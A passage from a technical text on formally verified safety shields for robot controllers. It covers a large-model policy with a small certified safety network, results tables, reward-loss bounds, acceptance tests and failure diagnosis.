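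### Large models with a small safety module

Formal verifiers can't handle the large models that now control some robots from camera images and written instructions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the policy in two. A large model interprets the image and instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines this list with safety-sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, to choose the action.

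The team checked only the small network, but did so for every list the controller could produce. The assurance therefore doesn't depend on the large model interpreting the scene correctly. It covers only rules that can be stated in terms of the safety sensors' readings, so it excludes, for example, a rule against putting a glass too close to the edge of a table.

The check used an extended version of ε-ProVe, so it is also probabilistic. At runtime, the shield replaces an action only if the input is in an uncertified region and the action is unsafe.

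| Task | Inputs certified | Actions replaced | Success, without and with shield | Violations, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

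The share of certified inputs poorly predicted how often the shield replaced actions. Indoors, the pretrained model had the larger certified share, but the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often as the other model's. Although the shield replaced only about one in 90 of the pretrained model's actions, success fell by 12 percentage points. The share of episodes that ended in neither success nor a violation rose from 17 to 32 percent, presumably because the robot ran out of time.

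The paper attributes the generally small losses to a theorem that limits the lost reward to

T · d · u · R_max

where T is the number of steps in an episode, u is the uncertified share of inputs and R_max is the highest reward an episode can bring. The factor d measures how strongly the agent's visits concentrate on particular inputs, and it is at least 1. Indoors, with T = 500 and u = 0.211, the bound is at least 105 times the highest possible reward, so it excludes nothing. Even in the Playground task it is three times the highest reward. The measured rewards are the useful evidence here.

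The team also ran the indoor policy on a real robot for 18 episodes. The robot reached its goal in 61 percent of episodes with or without the shield, but it collided in 28 percent without the shield and in none with it. With so few episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15 percent. To keep the calculation manageable, the team used only 100 samples per region for this robot and reported 97.6 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume was unsafe. Under the original formula, 100 samples support only 39 percent confidence for that limit, even for a single region. A designer should recalculate the confidence before relying on so few samples.

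### Acceptance tests

A finished shield should first pass a closure test. For every state in the set it defends and every action it allows there, all possible next states must also lie in the set. In a finite model, a short program can check every state-action pair. This program should be separate from the solver so that one mistake doesn't affect both. The layered shield on the track has 13 pairs to check.

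The shield must also have a safe action in every state that may arise, and test runs can miss a state where it has none. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield for a robot that navigates without a map. The shield must prevent collisions and stop the robot from repeating a recent action in nearly the same position. When it stored 100 moves and sorted actions into 3 groups, the shield found no safe action at some point in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 groups this never happened in 500 episodes, but a formal check proved that it still could. Even if the episodes are representative, 500 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent.

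The indoor rules of Corsi, Kim and Fox can leave a robot with no permitted action. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. If an obstacle is within 0.2 metres on the left, the rules forbid turning left and going forward. If one is that close on the right, they forbid turning right and going forward. With obstacles that close on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no command to stop. Its test arenas may never contain such a narrow passage, but the rules don't exclude it.

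If the shield uses proofs on demand, the designer should test it by making the prover fail to answer, both on every call and at random moments. Each time, the shield must send its safe action within the same control cycle. A late result must never release an action the shield has already refused. Measuring average times can't replace this test, because some checks take far longer than average. The slowest region check of Jäger and colleagues took almost 150 times the average, and they say the difference needs further investigation.

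Handovers need testing under the worst conditions the model allows. The designer can start the system at the edge of the recoverable region, add the longest delay and let an agent propose the most dangerous action at every step. Desai and colleagues deliberately inserted bugs into their drone's main controller, and the drone stayed safe. The tests should also include an agent trained only for reward, as well as one that acts at random.

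### Failure signs in operation

Any violation shows an error in the model or the software rather than bad luck. A violation soon after a handover usually means that the recoverable region is too large for the real machine or that the shield calls the fallback too late. The designer should repeat the handover in simulation from the recorded state, using the delays measured on the machine. If the simulated fallback succeeds, the model is missing something, such as wheel slip. If it fails, the error is in the proof or in the handover test.

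An agent can also get stuck at a border, repeatedly proposing an action that the shield refuses. In one of the tests by Kim and colleagues, an agent without its distance sensors collided in 78 percent of runs and succeeded in 22 percent. A shield prevented all the collisions but raised the success rate only to 40 percent, because in many of the remaining runs the agent oscillated until time ran out. Forbidding repeated actions raised success to 47 percent, and choosing the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed raised it to 69 percent. For fully trained agents, the two changes together gained only 3 to 5 percentage points. A rule against repetition can also forbid the last safe action, so the designer has to test again that a safe action always remains.

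The refusal records help find the cause. If the refused states are proven losing, the agent needs more training with the shield. If they are undetermined, splitting those cells may remove the restriction on the agent.

The number of proofs on demand should fall as the shield stores more results, at least for a machine that repeats its routes. If it doesn't fall, the designer should check how many proofs concern states the shield has already examined. Repeated successful proofs for the same states suggest a storage error, such as leaving the starting states out of the stored set. Repeated failures mean the shield keeps trying a proof that can't succeed, so it should record the failure and try again only after the fallback or the recoverable region has changed. If almost all the states are new, each proof may cover too small a set, or the system may never return to the same states. In the second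 case, the computing time would be better spent calculating a larger recoverable region in advance.
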